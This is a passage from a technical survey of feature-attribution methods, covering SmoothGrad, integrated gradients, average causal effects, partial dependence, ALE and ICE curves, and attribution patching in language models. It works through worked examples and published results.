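where z contains independent normal noise with standard deviation σ for every input. They recommend about 50 samples and a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values.

This average has a simple causal meaning. Define the smoothed model as the mean output under the noise, f_σ(x) = E[f(x + z)]. If f is Lipschitz, we can exchange the derivative and the expectation, as we did for m′(a), so

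∂f_σ/∂xᵢ = E[∂f/∂xᵢ (x + z)].

SmoothGrad is therefore the exact gradient of the smoothed model, as *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) also proves. Adding noise amounts to a small random intervention on all inputs at once. SmoothGrad measures how the mean output changes when the centre of these interventions shifts along one input.

There is another way to write this slope, without any gradients. The mean f_σ(x) is the integral of f(u)·p(u − x) over all inputs u, where p is the density of the noise. Only p depends on x, and for normal noise its derivative with respect to xᵢ is p(u − x)·(uᵢ − xᵢ)/σ². Hence

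∂f_σ/∂xᵢ = E[zᵢ·f(x + z)] / σ².

This is the covariance between the noise in input i and the output, divided by the variance of the noise. That ratio is the slope from regressing the output on the noise. *GLIME* (2023) and *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) use this to connect SmoothGrad with LIME, which fits a simple model around a case.

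The regression formula works even if the output jumps. For the threshold function that is 1 when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0, it gives a slope of 2.8 at (0, 0) with σ = 0.1, while the average gradient is zero.

Three one-input examples show that SmoothGrad and IG solve different problems. The table lists the gradient and SmoothGrad multiplied by the change in x, to make the numbers comparable. Both are evaluated at the end point of the change, and SmoothGrad uses σ = 0.1.

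| Model and change | True effect | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x), 0 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 1 |
| 1 − exp(−5x), 0 to 1 | 0.993 | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.993 |
| x + 0.01·sin(1000x), 0 to 1 | 1.008 | 6.62 | 1.00 | 1.008 |

SmoothGrad removes the rapid fluctuations but hardly helps with flat regions, unless the noise is large enough to reach beyond them. IG is exact for all three functions if we can compute the integral. But with 50 evenly spaced points, it gives 0.85 for the last function because the gradient fluctuates too quickly between the points.

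An input's SmoothGrad score also still depends on the values of the other inputs. For f = ab at (3, 100), the score of a is the average of b under the noise, which is still 100 rather than the population mean of b. SmoothGrad has the thin surface problem too, because random noise moves an image off the surface.

Smilkov and colleagues judged their method mainly by eye. In a random sample of 200 photographs, they found its maps more coherent than those of the gradient or IG. They acknowledged that a map that looks noisy might describe the network faithfully. Later tests have had mixed results. For the two residual networks that Ye and Farnia trained on different photographs, smoothing raised the similarity of the gradient maps from 0.163 to 0.227, so most of the disagreement remained. They also prove that more noise improves the guaranteed stability, but the smoothed map can differ more from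 the original gradient. They suggest prioritizing fidelity when looking for the cause of a network's mistake, and stability when using networks to learn about the world.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* tested SmoothGrad on six image classifiers, including three transformers. One test revealed pixels from highest score to lowest and measured how quickly the network's confidence rose. SmoothGrad did worst of six methods on every network. On EVA-02, a transformer, it scored 0.39, compared with 0.56 for IG. This is unsurprising, since SmoothGrad measures the effects of small changes and revealing a pixel is a large one.

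Smoothing offers some protection against manipulated inputs. Dombrowski and colleagues recovered nearly the original maps by increasing the noise in SmoothGrad. Replacing each ReLU with a rounded version, (1/β)·log(1 + exp(βu)), while computing the map also worked. They prove that the two methods are equivalent for a single neuron, given a particular kind of noise. For deep networks, the methods only produce similar maps, but the rounded version needs one backward pass instead of 10 to 50. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, although Dombrowski and colleagues found this much harder.

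## Does computing the average effect directly do better?

SmoothGrad and integrated gradients (IG) improve on a single gradient by averaging many of them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compute the average causal effect (ACE) directly. Doing so removes the dependence on a single case, which they call bias. It can also detect effects beyond flat regions because it changes the input by a finite amount.

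### The method step by step

The method computes the ACE of one input x in five steps:

1. Choose a range for x and a grid of evenly spaced values a within it.
2. For each a, construct an average case μ in which x equals a and every other input equals its mean in the training data.
3. Estimate the interventional expectation as m(a) ≈ f(μ) + ½·Tr(H·C).
4. Fit a polynomial to the estimates of m(a).
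5. Average the polynomial over the range, with equal weight for every value, and subtract this baseline.

In step 3, H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f at μ. C is the covariance matrix of the inputs, with zeros in the row and column for x because the intervention holds x fixed. Tr(H·C) multiplies each second derivative by the matching covariance and adds up the results. The formula comes from a second-order Taylor expansion of f around μ. The first-order terms disappear because the average deviation from the mean is zero.

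If f = x·z² and z is 1 in half the cases and 3 in the rest, then z has mean 2 and variance 1. At μ = (a, 2), the output is 4a. The second derivative with respect to z is 2a, so the correction is ½ × 2a × 1 = a. The total is 5a, which matches the direct average (a + 9a)/2. The formula is exact here because f is quadratic in z.

The formula needs only the product of H and C, so there is no need to compute H itself. Chattopadhyay and colleagues split C into directions v and measure the curvature along each one from three outputs:

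[f(μ + εv) + f(μ − εv) − 2f(μ)] / ε², with ε = 10⁻⁶.

The sum over all directions equals Tr(H·C), which is why the running time falls from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds. However, two of the reported three forward passes are batches with one input per direction, or up to 784 inputs each for a digit image.

The fitted polynomial, called a causal regressor, estimates m(a) between the grid values without running the network again. A Bayesian procedure chooses the polynomial's degree. The fit also includes an uncertainty estimate, so the user can see where the grid needs more values.

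A single extreme record can greatly shift the uniform baseline in step 5. Suppose the range runs from the lowest to the highest recorded dose, and someone adds one 30 mg record to the drug network's data. The baseline then rises from 6 to 600 mmHg, and the ACE of a 3 mg dose drops from +12 to −582. The difference between the ACEs of two doses stays the same, but a comparison of the dose with other inputs could change completely.

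Chattopadhyay and colleagues give two reasons for not averaging the output over the records. The first, computing time, is a fair concern. The second is that the average would have a high variance when there are many inputs. But the standard error of a mean over n randomly chosen records is the standard deviation of the output divided by √n, however many inputs there are. If the output is a probability, its standard deviation is at most 0.5, so 1,000 records give a standard error of at most 0.016.

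### The experiments

The first experiment used the Iris data, which are measurements of three species of flower. A small network predicted the species from the length and width of the petals and sepals. The ACE curves showed that small petals favour *setosa*, medium ones *versicolor* and large ones *virginica*. A decision tree trained on the same data split the flowers by petal width in the same places. Plotting the whole curve is especially useful for *versicolor*, because its curve rises and then falls, so its average slope could be close to zero.

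The second experiment is the most informative, because the researchers tested the scores by replacing inputs. They generated sequences of 10 to 15 numbers. The first three numbers were close to 1 in one class and close to −1 in the other. The remaining numbers were noise around 0 in both classes. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one number at a time, learned to tell the classes apart with 98.94% accuracy. The researchers then replaced one of the first three numbers with noise in a million test sequences and counted how many predictions changed.

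| | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE score | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0 |
| IG score | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.2 |
| Changed predictions per million | 1,956 | 9 | 0 |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues emphasise the third number, for which the ACE is zero and IG is not. They conclude that the network does not use this number and that correlations between the inputs caused IG's nonzero value. However, the ACE ranks the second number above the first, even though replacing the first changed over 200 times as many predictions as replacing the second. IG ranks all three in the same order as the replacement test.

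The explanation for IG's error is also doubtful. IG uses only the network, the input and the baseline, so correlations in the test data cannot affect it. If the network ignored the third number, the gradient for that number would be zero everywhere, and so would its IG score. A score of 0.2 means the output responds to the third number somewhere between the baseline and the input. Replacing the number could still leave every prediction unchanged, because a prediction changes only when the output crosses the threshold between the classes. The ACE score of zero is also ambiguous, because the researchers set all negative scores to zero before showing them.

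The average test error does not settle the ranking. Replacing the first number raised it from 0.01059 to 0.01068, and replacing the second raised it to 0.01072, which slightly favours the ACE. But if this error is the share of wrong predictions, nine changes in a million could raise it by at most 0.000009, which is less than either rise. The error must therefore measure something else or come from other sequences.

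The third experiment used flight data from NASA. A recurrent network predicted a flight's trajectory, with each output serving as the next input, so here earlier inputs do cause later ones. The researchers therefore set the input to the chosen value in every training flight, ran the network forward, and estimated the means and covariances from the simulated flights. They examined a landing on a slippery runway where the pilot could not brake in time. For the sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown, the method found strong effects from acceleration, pitch and roll up to seven seconds earlier, which agreed with the flight recorder report. It showed no clear pattern for a normal flight, while the IG maps of the two flights looked more alike. However, the researchers compared only two flights, by eye, and the report describes what happened to the aircraft, which may differ from what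 the network relied on.

A final experiment used a network that generates images of digits from ten class variables and ten continuous ones. Setting a digit's class variable brightened the pixels that form that digit. One continuous variable rotated the digit 8, another scaled it, and the other eight had no visible effect. This experiment is the cleanest because the continuous inputs are independent by design and the researchers averaged over random draws instead of using the Taylor formula.

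IG was the only other attribution method in these experiments. The experiments do not compare the Taylor estimate with a direct average over the training records, so they do not show how accurate the estimate is.

### Networks made of flat pieces

The Taylor formula assumes smooth activation functions, but the Iris network used ReLU, which makes the second derivatives zero almost everywhere. Unless a smooth final step follows, such as the conversion of scores to probabilities, the correction disappears and the formula reduces to

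m(a) ≈ f(μ),

the output for one average case. Statisticians know the corresponding difference as an effect "at the means".

This can be quite wrong. Take f = max(0, x + z) again, with a standard normal z. Raising x from −1 to −0.1 increases the mean output from 0.08 to 0.35, because the output is above zero when z is large enough. But the average case has z = 0, so the formula gives 0 at both values of x, and therefore an effect of 0. The method was introduced to deal with flat regions, but it can still miss an effect when the average case is in a flat region.

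The fast version also has a problem at kinks. At x = 0 in this example, the average case lies exactly on the kink, so the three outputs used to measure curvature are 10⁻⁶, 0 and 0. Dividing by ε² and halving gives a correction of 500,000, while the true mean is 0.40. In a real network, the average case would rarely land this close to a kink, but an evenly spaced grid that includes zero makes it more likely.

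In *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, Khademi and Honavar (2020) object that the method works only for neural networks and requires access to their structure and parameters. They propose treating the model's inputs and outputs as observational data. Their method weights the records to make the studied input independent of the others, estimates the effect by regression, and sets the estimate to zero unless it is statistically significant.

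This avoids the Hessian, but it gives up an advantage of having a model to experiment on. Doctors weight records because they cannot give every patient every dose. Anyone who can run the model can set the input to *a* in every record and average the outputs, without assuming there are no unmeasured common causes.

### An older curve

That simple procedure produces the partial dependence curve, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. In general, the interventional expectation averages f(a, z) over p(z | do(x = a)), the distribution of the other inputs after the intervention. If x does not cause them, this is their usual distribution p(z), and the average gives Friedman's curve. The ACE of Chattopadhyay and colleagues is therefore a partial dependence curve minus its average over the range. Friedman's curve already provided such a global view of a network, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues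 write that no other attribution method can.

Zhao and Hastie (2019) point out in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* that the formula is also the same as the back-door adjustment Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects from observational data. The weighted average of recovery rates for the kidney stone patients is an example of this adjustment. Friedman arrived at the formula for a different reason, which is that partial dependence recovers u up to a constant if f = u(x) + v(z), and up to a constant factor if f = u(x)·v(z). Averaging the output over only the cases with x = a has neither property.

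When inputs cause one another, the curve shows only natural direct effects, according to *Causal Dependence Plots*. Methods such as the one by Michiels and colleagues instead follow the known causal links between inputs.

### Combinations that never occur

Inputs that do not cause one another may still be strongly correlated, and setting one input to a in every record then creates combinations that the network never saw in training. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, tested how much this matters with two inputs that are almost equal in every record. The true relationship was y = x₁ + x₂², plus a little noise. A small neural network trained on 200 records predicted y about as well as the noise allowed. Apley repeated this with 50 new data sets and plotted the partial dependence curves of all 50 networks. Many of the curves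 were too far from the true line and parabola to be useful.

Computing m(0.2) for x₁ requires evaluating each network at points such as (0.2, 0.9), where nothing in training determined its output. A tree model trained on similar data without noise had the same problem. It overestimated the output in the corner with no data, where x₁ is low and x₂ is high, so its curve for x₁ was much too high at low values.

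Each curve still correctly describes interventions on its own network, but 50 networks that perform about equally well on the data have very different average effects. Gradients have the same problem, as the last section described, so switching to average effects does not solve it.

Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), makes only small changes:

1. Divide the range of x into intervals, and assign each record to the interval that contains its actual x.
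2. In each record, move x from the lower end of its interval to the upper end and note the change in output.
3. Average the changes within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest.

With very narrow intervals, this becomes

ALE(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x (t, Z) | X = t] dt,

up to a constant. In Apley's test, x₂² cancels out of every difference for x₁ because each record keeps its own x₂. The ALE curves were close to the truth for all 50 networks.

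ALE also needs fewer runs, with two per record and input, compared with 50 for a partial dependence curve with 50 points. The binning method of Gkolemis and colleagues is a version of ALE that replaces the differences with exact gradients, so one pass per record covers all inputs. This method builds an average effect from pointwise gradients, but it uses each gradient only over a short distance and combines it with the gradients of similar cases.

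The small steps help only if one input can change slightly, with the others held fixed, and still give a realistic record. In the loan example from the last section, tax is always 40% of income, so changing income alone by any amount creates an impossible applicant. The altered score has an income gradient of 400.1 for every applicant, so its ALE curve also has a slope of 400.1.

### Which curve describes an intervention?

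ALE and partial dependence can give different results even when the function is known. Apley considers f = x₁x₂, where both inputs are standard normal with correlation ρ. The partial dependence at x₁ = t is t·E[x₂] = 0 for every t. ALE instead averages the gradient with respect to x₁, which is x₂, over cases with x₁ = t, giving E[x₂ | x₁ = t] = ρt. Integrating and centring this gives ρ(x₁² − 1)/2. (The 2016 version of the paper prints twice this value.) With ρ = 0.8, the effect of raising x₁ from 0 to 2 is 1.6 under ALE and 0 under partial dependence.

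Changing x₁ from 0 to 2 in every record leaves the mean output unchanged, so partial dependence is correct for this intervention. ALE adds up small effects in different groups of cases. The cases near x₁ = 2 have a high x₂, so their slopes are positive. Apley considers the debate largely academic, because when inputs interact this strongly, neither curve should be read without looking at the interaction.

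Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"*, gives the conditions under which partial dependence and ALE can be read causally. Partial dependence describes the effect on the model's output of setting x₁ if x₂ does not respond to x₁. ALE can be read as an accumulated natural direct effect only if no hidden cause influences both inputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues allow such a hidden cause, as with neighbouring pixels, so in their setting partial dependence has a causal reading and ALE generally does not.

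ALE can still be the better tool for describing how the network behaves on realistic inputs. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) warns about attacks that manipulate partial dependence plots, but also cites an argument by Grömping that these plots are conceptually sounder than ALE. The choice can matter because, when inputs are highly correlated, importance scores often differ drastically depending on whether they use the overall distribution of the other inputs or their distribution given x (*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, 2025).

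### Effects that cancel

Opposite effects cancel in an average, as the last section showed for an input multiplied by a random sign. In the product x₁x₂, if the inputs are independent with means of zero, both ACEs are zero at every value, although the two inputs fully determine the output. For this product, the gradient gives each input's effect correctly in every case, while the ACE of x₁ is correct only when x₂ = 0, even though Chattopadhyay and colleagues used products to argue against gradients.

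Zhao has an even simpler version in which both inputs are 1 or −1 with equal probability. If the model outputs the product of x₁ and x₂, flipping x₁ always flips the output. Yet the output is 1 half of the time whether x₁ is 1 or −1, so one couldn't tell that x₁ matters even from the full distribution of outputs after an intervention, only by comparing the outputs for the same case before and after the change.

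In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) therefore draw a separate curve for each record, showing f(a, z) as a varies and the record's own z stays fixed. They call these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, and their average is the partial dependence curve. For x₁x₂, the ICE curves are straight lines with slopes ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive, and their average is flat. If a model has no interactions between x and the other inputs, the curves are parallel.

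Drawing them requires no extra runs, since they use the same outputs as the average. *Effector* (2024), a Python package, scores how much variation each average curve hides. If the score is high, the package divides the cases into regions with weaker interactions and draws one curve for each. For x₁x₂ with standard normal inputs, the slopes with respect to x₁ have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Splitting the cases by the sign of x₂ gives average slopes of 0.80 and −0.80 and reduces the standard deviation within each half to 0.60. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) lists other methods of this kind, including one that chooses the intervals of an ALE curve to balance bias against variance.

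### Finite changes in individual cases

One can also compute effects for individual cases first and average them only where it makes sense. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* recommends forward differences, f(x + h, z) − f(x, z), which it calls forward marginal effects. These are individual causal effects for a step h that the user chooses, such as 5 kg of body weight, and h can change several inputs together.

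A single difference does not describe what happens along the way, so the method adds a non-linearity measure. Draw a straight line between the outputs at the start and the end of the step. Let A be the squared distance between the model and this line, added up along the step, and let B be the squared distance between the model and its own mean over the step. The measure is

1 − A/B.

The non-linearity measure equals 1 if the model is straight along the step, and it is negative if a constant would fit the model better than the line between the step's endpoints. For f = x(2 − x), going from 0 to 2 has a forward marginal effect of 0, the same as the IG score in the last section. But the non-linearity measure is −5, so the user knows that the model's output changes along the step even though the effect is 0.

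The starting gradient can fail even when the measure is high. When the first patient's dose in the drug network goes from 1 to 3 mg, the output x² rises by 8 mmHg and the measure is 0.90, which just meets the paper's threshold for near-linearity. But the gradient at 1 mg predicts a rise of only 4 mmHg. The line from start to end is more useful but also inexact. It predicts a rise of 4 mmHg for the first milligram, while the true rise is 3 mmHg.

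The paper argues against relying on a single average, using a model that predicts how tasters will rate 4,898 white wines. Raising the pH by 0.3 had an average effect close to zero on the predicted rating. A decision tree then split the wines once, at the point that best separated different effects. For wines below about 11.4% alcohol, the same change raised the predicted rating by 0.12 on average, while for wines above that level it lowered the rating by 0.39. The tree found the same split in all 500 random subsamples of the data.

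Alcohol had an average effect of only 0.06 but large effects on individual wines. In such cases, reporting "no effect" on average would be accurate but misleading. Forward marginal effects have the same problem with unrealistic inputs as partial dependence, but the steps are smaller and each case is checked. The researchers excluded wines that a change would push outside the range of combinations in the data.

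### Gradual changes to a photograph

For images, the difficulty is choosing what to change. The effect of brightening a single pixel is rarely of interest, whether for one photograph or on average. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler change a property that people can name, such as the colour of a dog's fur. An image-editing network follows a text instruction, and a setting controls how strongly the network applies it. Increasing the setting step by step produces a series of photographs in which the fur gradually darkens.

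They run the classifier on each photograph and estimate the slope of its output at each step from the neighbouring outputs. The expected property gradient magnitude is the average absolute slope over all n steps:

(1/n) × Σ |∂F/∂x|,

where x is the strength of the edit and F is the classifier's output. A value of 0.01 means that the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step.

Taking absolute values keeps increases and decreases in the output from cancelling out. Penzel and Denzler give the example of a young person whose brown hair turns grey and then white. An age classifier might first predict an older person and then return to a younger one, because white-blonde hair is fashionable. Comparing only the first and last photographs would show no effect. But random fluctuations also add up when absolute values are used, so Penzel and Denzler compare the score with those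 from 10,000 random shufflings of the outputs.

The score was tested on three classifiers that tell cats from dogs. The first learned from ordinary photographs, the second only from dark cats and light dogs, and the third only from light cats and dark dogs. For a single photograph of a light dog, their fur colour scores were 0.0099, 0.0109 and 0.0110, respectively. The ordinary classifier therefore scored only about 10% lower than the two biased ones, although only the biased ones changed their prediction as the fur darkened. The scores differed more clearly when averaged over all test photographs of dark cats, at 0.0015, 0.0047 and 0.0031.

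The main comparison tests whether a score can predict if an edit will change the classifier's prediction. For the other methods, Penzel and Denzler measured how much the explanation map changed between the original and edited photographs. They chose the best threshold for each method. In the second task, the edit blended a coloured patch into skin photographs. Such patches are more common in photographs of harmless moles, so a classifier may learn to treat them as a sign that a mole is harmless.

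| Classifier | Property gradient | IG | Occlusion | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, ordinary training | 86.1% | 84.8% | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Pets, dark cats and light dogs | 84.3% | 64.8% | 67.7% | 58.6% |
| Pets, light cats and dark dogs | 82.2% | 64.1% | 67.1% | 56.5% |
| Skin, ResNet18 | 95.5% | 78.6% | 78.8% | 76.1% |
| Skin, vision transformer | 95.1% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 76.0% |

The property gradient has a large advantage wherever the classifiers were biased, but the comparison is uneven. It uses the classifier's outputs during the same edit whose result it has to predict, while the other methods produce maps of important regions, which weren't designed for this task. For the ordinary pet classifier, all the other methods score almost the same, which suggests that they do little better than always predicting "no change". Penzel and Denzler present their method as a complement to such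 maps, not a replacement.

The scores also differed between biased and unbiased training in the skin task. For melanoma photographs, the average score of ResNet18 was 0.0053 after training on data in which half of the harmless moles had patches, and 0.0006 after training without patches. As the patch became more visible, the biased network's average prediction changed from melanoma to harmless.

But a score taken at one point in training can be misleading. Penzel and Denzler trained eight kinds of network to recognise young faces and tracked how strongly grey hair affected the prediction for one person. In one network, the effect rose and fell sharply from one round of training to the next, even though that network classified the original photograph correctly every time.

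The method can examine only properties that someone thinks of in advance, and it depends on the image editor. If the editor also changes the background or the shape of the head while darkening the fur, the score includes those effects. People can at least look at the edited photographs, unlike the imaginary cases behind an average effect.

Some interventions can be made without an editor. Penzel and Denzler put a toy elephant, a giraffe and a stegosaurus on a turntable and photographed them as they rotated. The image-text model CLIP matched each toy best with its correct name when the toy stood sideways, and worst when it faced towards or away from the camera. Because the toys were physically rotated, every photograph showed something that can really occur.

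## How well do gradients predict interventions inside neural networks?

Changing an activation inside a neural network is easy, unlike changing only the colour of a dog's fur in a photograph. Activations are continuous values that a program can overwrite while the network runs, and the later layers recompute everything that depends on them. Researchers can therefore estimate an effect from a gradient, carry out the intervention, and compare the estimate with the measured effect. Most of these comparisons use language models.

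### Patching one component

Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A good language model continues with "Mary". A second prompt swaps the names, which changes the right answer. To find the parts of the network that use the names, researchers apply activation patching:

1. Run the network on the second prompt and store the activation a′ of one component, such as an attention head, which moves information between words.
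2. Run the network on the first prompt, but overwrite the component's own activation a with a′.
3. Measure the change in some score of the output, such as the log-probability of "Mary".

If M is the score as a function of this activation, the effect is M(a′) − M(a). Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the second step with the do-notation of causal inference. Earlier components keep their values and later ones respond, so the result is the component's total effect. In terms of the prompt, it is the indirect effect that runs through this component, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?*

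Patching every component takes one run for each. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate,

∇M(a)·(a′ − a),

the gradient times the change in activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all components.

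Both numbers are individual effects for one pair of prompts, and they depend on which run receives the patch. Suppose the output is the product of two activations, u and v, which both equal 1 in the first run and 3 in the second. Copying u = 3 into the first run raises the output from 1 to 3, an effect of +2. Copying u = 1 into the second run lowers the output from 9 to 3, an effect of −6. The gradient estimates, 1 × 2 and 3 × −2, are exact because the output is linear in u.

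Researchers often average these effects over many prompts. Each pair of prompts has its own a and a′, so the result differs from the ACE m(b) − m(a), which uses the same two values for every case. As with the ACE, effects of opposite sign can cancel. Kramár and colleagues define a component's importance as the absolute value of its average effect, but their gradient estimate takes absolute values before averaging. The estimate can therefore be large for a head whose importance is zero, even if every gradient is exact.

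### How large are the errors?

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the two kinds of patching on language models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The three tasks were the name swap above, completing facts, and completing a sentence about a war so that the war ends in a later year than it began. For the last two tasks, the second prompt had a random token in the third position.

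The target is the effect on the same prompt, so there is no interaction error, only curvature error. With δ = a′ − a, and H for the matrix of second derivatives of M,

M(a′) − M(a) = ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

For small changes, the remainder shrinks with the cube of δ's size. Storing H would take too much memory, but the correction needs only the product Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product. Software can compute it by taking the dot product of the gradient with δ and differentiating the result. The corrected estimate takes about three times as long as an ordinary backward pass.

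The second-order term can also make the estimate worse. On the earlier curve, 1 − exp(−5x), raising x from 0 to 1 has an effect of 0.993. The gradient at 0 gives an estimate of 5, and adding the second-order term gives 5 − 12.5 = −7.5. Splitting the change into five steps, and recomputing the gradient and second derivative at the start of each, gives 0.79. Zhang and Wang do the same for activations, and prove that the bound on the remaining error falls with the square of the number of steps.

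The main measure, top-5 relative error, is the average absolute error of the estimates for the five components with the largest true effects, divided by the range of the true effects. The last column of the table shows results from averaging gradients at ten points as one component moves from a to a′ and the rest of the run stays fixed.

| Task and model | Gradient | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Ten-point average |
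|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Names, Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Names, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Names, Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Names, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Years, GPT-2 | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Years, Pythia-410M | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% | 24.6% |
| Years, Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.6% | – | – |
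| Years, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | – |
| Facts, Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Facts, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% | 32.0% |
| Facts, Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Facts, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |
| Facts, Gemma-2-9B | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | – |

The gradient's error ranges from 7.4% to 68.7%. The five-step correction works well for most of the name swaps, including those on Llama-3.1-8B, where it cuts the error from 19.8% to 3.5%. On Pythia-410M, the changes in activation are too large for a single step, which more than doubles the error.

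For facts, all the corrected errors are still above 30%. Estimating zero for every component would usually give an error below 100% on this scale, so 60% is poor. Curvature alone can't easily explain errors this large. With enough points, multiplying the average in the last column by the change gives the exact effect of the patch. Yet with 10 points, the error for Pythia-410M on facts is still 64%. On the same model's name swaps, the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35, so adding points did not reduce it. Either the output changes very abruptly along the path, or some of the error has another source, such as a mismatch between the change the gradient measures and the one the intervention makes.

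The most important heads also seem much harder to estimate than typical ones. For Pythia-410M on factual prompts, the median relative error across all heads was only 4.1%.

Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2, which detects repeated words, ranks 7th by intervention on the name swaps, with an effect of 0.765. Its gradient estimate is 0.174, which puts it in 27th place. Adding the second-order term of 0.230 moves it up to 12th, but the estimate is still too low by 0.361. Corrections like this matter most for heads near the cutoff of a list of important heads. For GPT-2 on the year task, the five-step correction raised the average overlap with the true top five from 70% to 83%. One-step corrections hardly changed how well the full ranking of heads agreed with the interventions.

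To decide which estimates to correct, Zhang and Wang define a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the gradient estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2·|∇M·δ|).

Despite the score's name, a high value means an unreliable estimate. For the GPT-2 head, R is 0.230/0.174 = 1.32, far above the suggested threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. The score was much more accurate without the quarter of components whose activations changed least. For GPT-2 on the name swaps, correcting only the heads flagged at a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the computation.

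### Where does the curvature come from?

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the downstream network, meaning everything between the patched component and the output. They tested this on neurons, each of which applies an activation function f to its input z. The second derivative of the final score with respect to z was 2 to 66 times as large as f″(z), and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Using f″(z) alone to correct the estimates gave errors above 750%.

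For attention heads, the conclusion is hard to dispute, because the patch replaces the head's output and all later processing of that output is downstream of the head. For neurons, other results in the same paper point to the activation function, f. Copying a neuron's input from another run has the same true effect as copying its output, but in Pythia-2.8B the gradient's median error was 35% for neuron inputs and 6% for neuron outputs. Only f lies between the two, so most of the error for inputs must come from the nonlinearity of f.

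The chain rule reconciles these findings. If g is the downstream network, the score is g(f(z)), and its second derivative is

g″·f′² + g′·f″.

The curvature of the activation function, f″, contributes to the total curvature in proportion to the downstream slope g′, which can be large, tiny or negative. Comparing the total with f″ alone ignores g′, which could explain the low correlation even when g is nearly linear. Kramár and colleagues patch neuron outputs because the final score is closer to linear in them.

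The type of component therefore makes a big difference to the error. These are median errors for Pythia-410M:

| Component | Gradient | One-step correction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neuron output | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Neuron input | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |

The residual stream is the running total of the layers' outputs, so patching it changes far more than patching one head does. Changing one feature of a sparse autoencoder is a much smaller intervention. For about 2,500 such features in each of two GPT-2 layers, gradient estimates had a correlation of more than 0.999 with the effects of the interventions.

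### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Two years earlier, Kramár and colleagues had looked for components that gradients miss altogether. They found two main reasons.

The first is saturated attention. An attention head divides its attention among words according to scores, which it computes by comparing a query from one word with keys from the others. With two words, the attention to the first is 1/(1 + exp(−s)), where s is the difference between their scores. Suppose s is 8 in the first run and −2 in the second. Patching lowers the attention from 0.9997 to 0.12, a change of −0.88. But the curve is almost flat at s = 8, so the gradient predicts a change of only −0.0034, about 260 times too small. The 2026 paper's reliability score, R, is about 5 here and would flag the error, but the paper's one-step correction would only change the estimate to −0.02.

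Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention exactly and use a gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two ordinary runs of the network.

The second reason is that a component can influence the output both directly and through later layers. When these two effects nearly cancel, a small error in one causes a large relative error in the total. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of +0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is +0.01, a tenth of the true value.

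The remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. If a single layer carries the whole indirect effect in this example, blocking it gives an estimate of 1.00. In a network with 24 layers, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.01. GradDrop divides the sum by 23 rather than 24, which gives 0.053. This is only about half of the true effect, but it makes the component much less likely to be overlooked. GradDrop requires one extra backward pass per layer.

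The researchers tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting how many runs each method took to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. Plain attribution patching beat the gradient-free alternatives, such as patching random groups, and the combined method, AtP*, found some of the components that plain attribution patching missed. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to differ between prompts. They assessed only how well the methods ranked components, so the results do not show how accurate the estimated effect sizes are.

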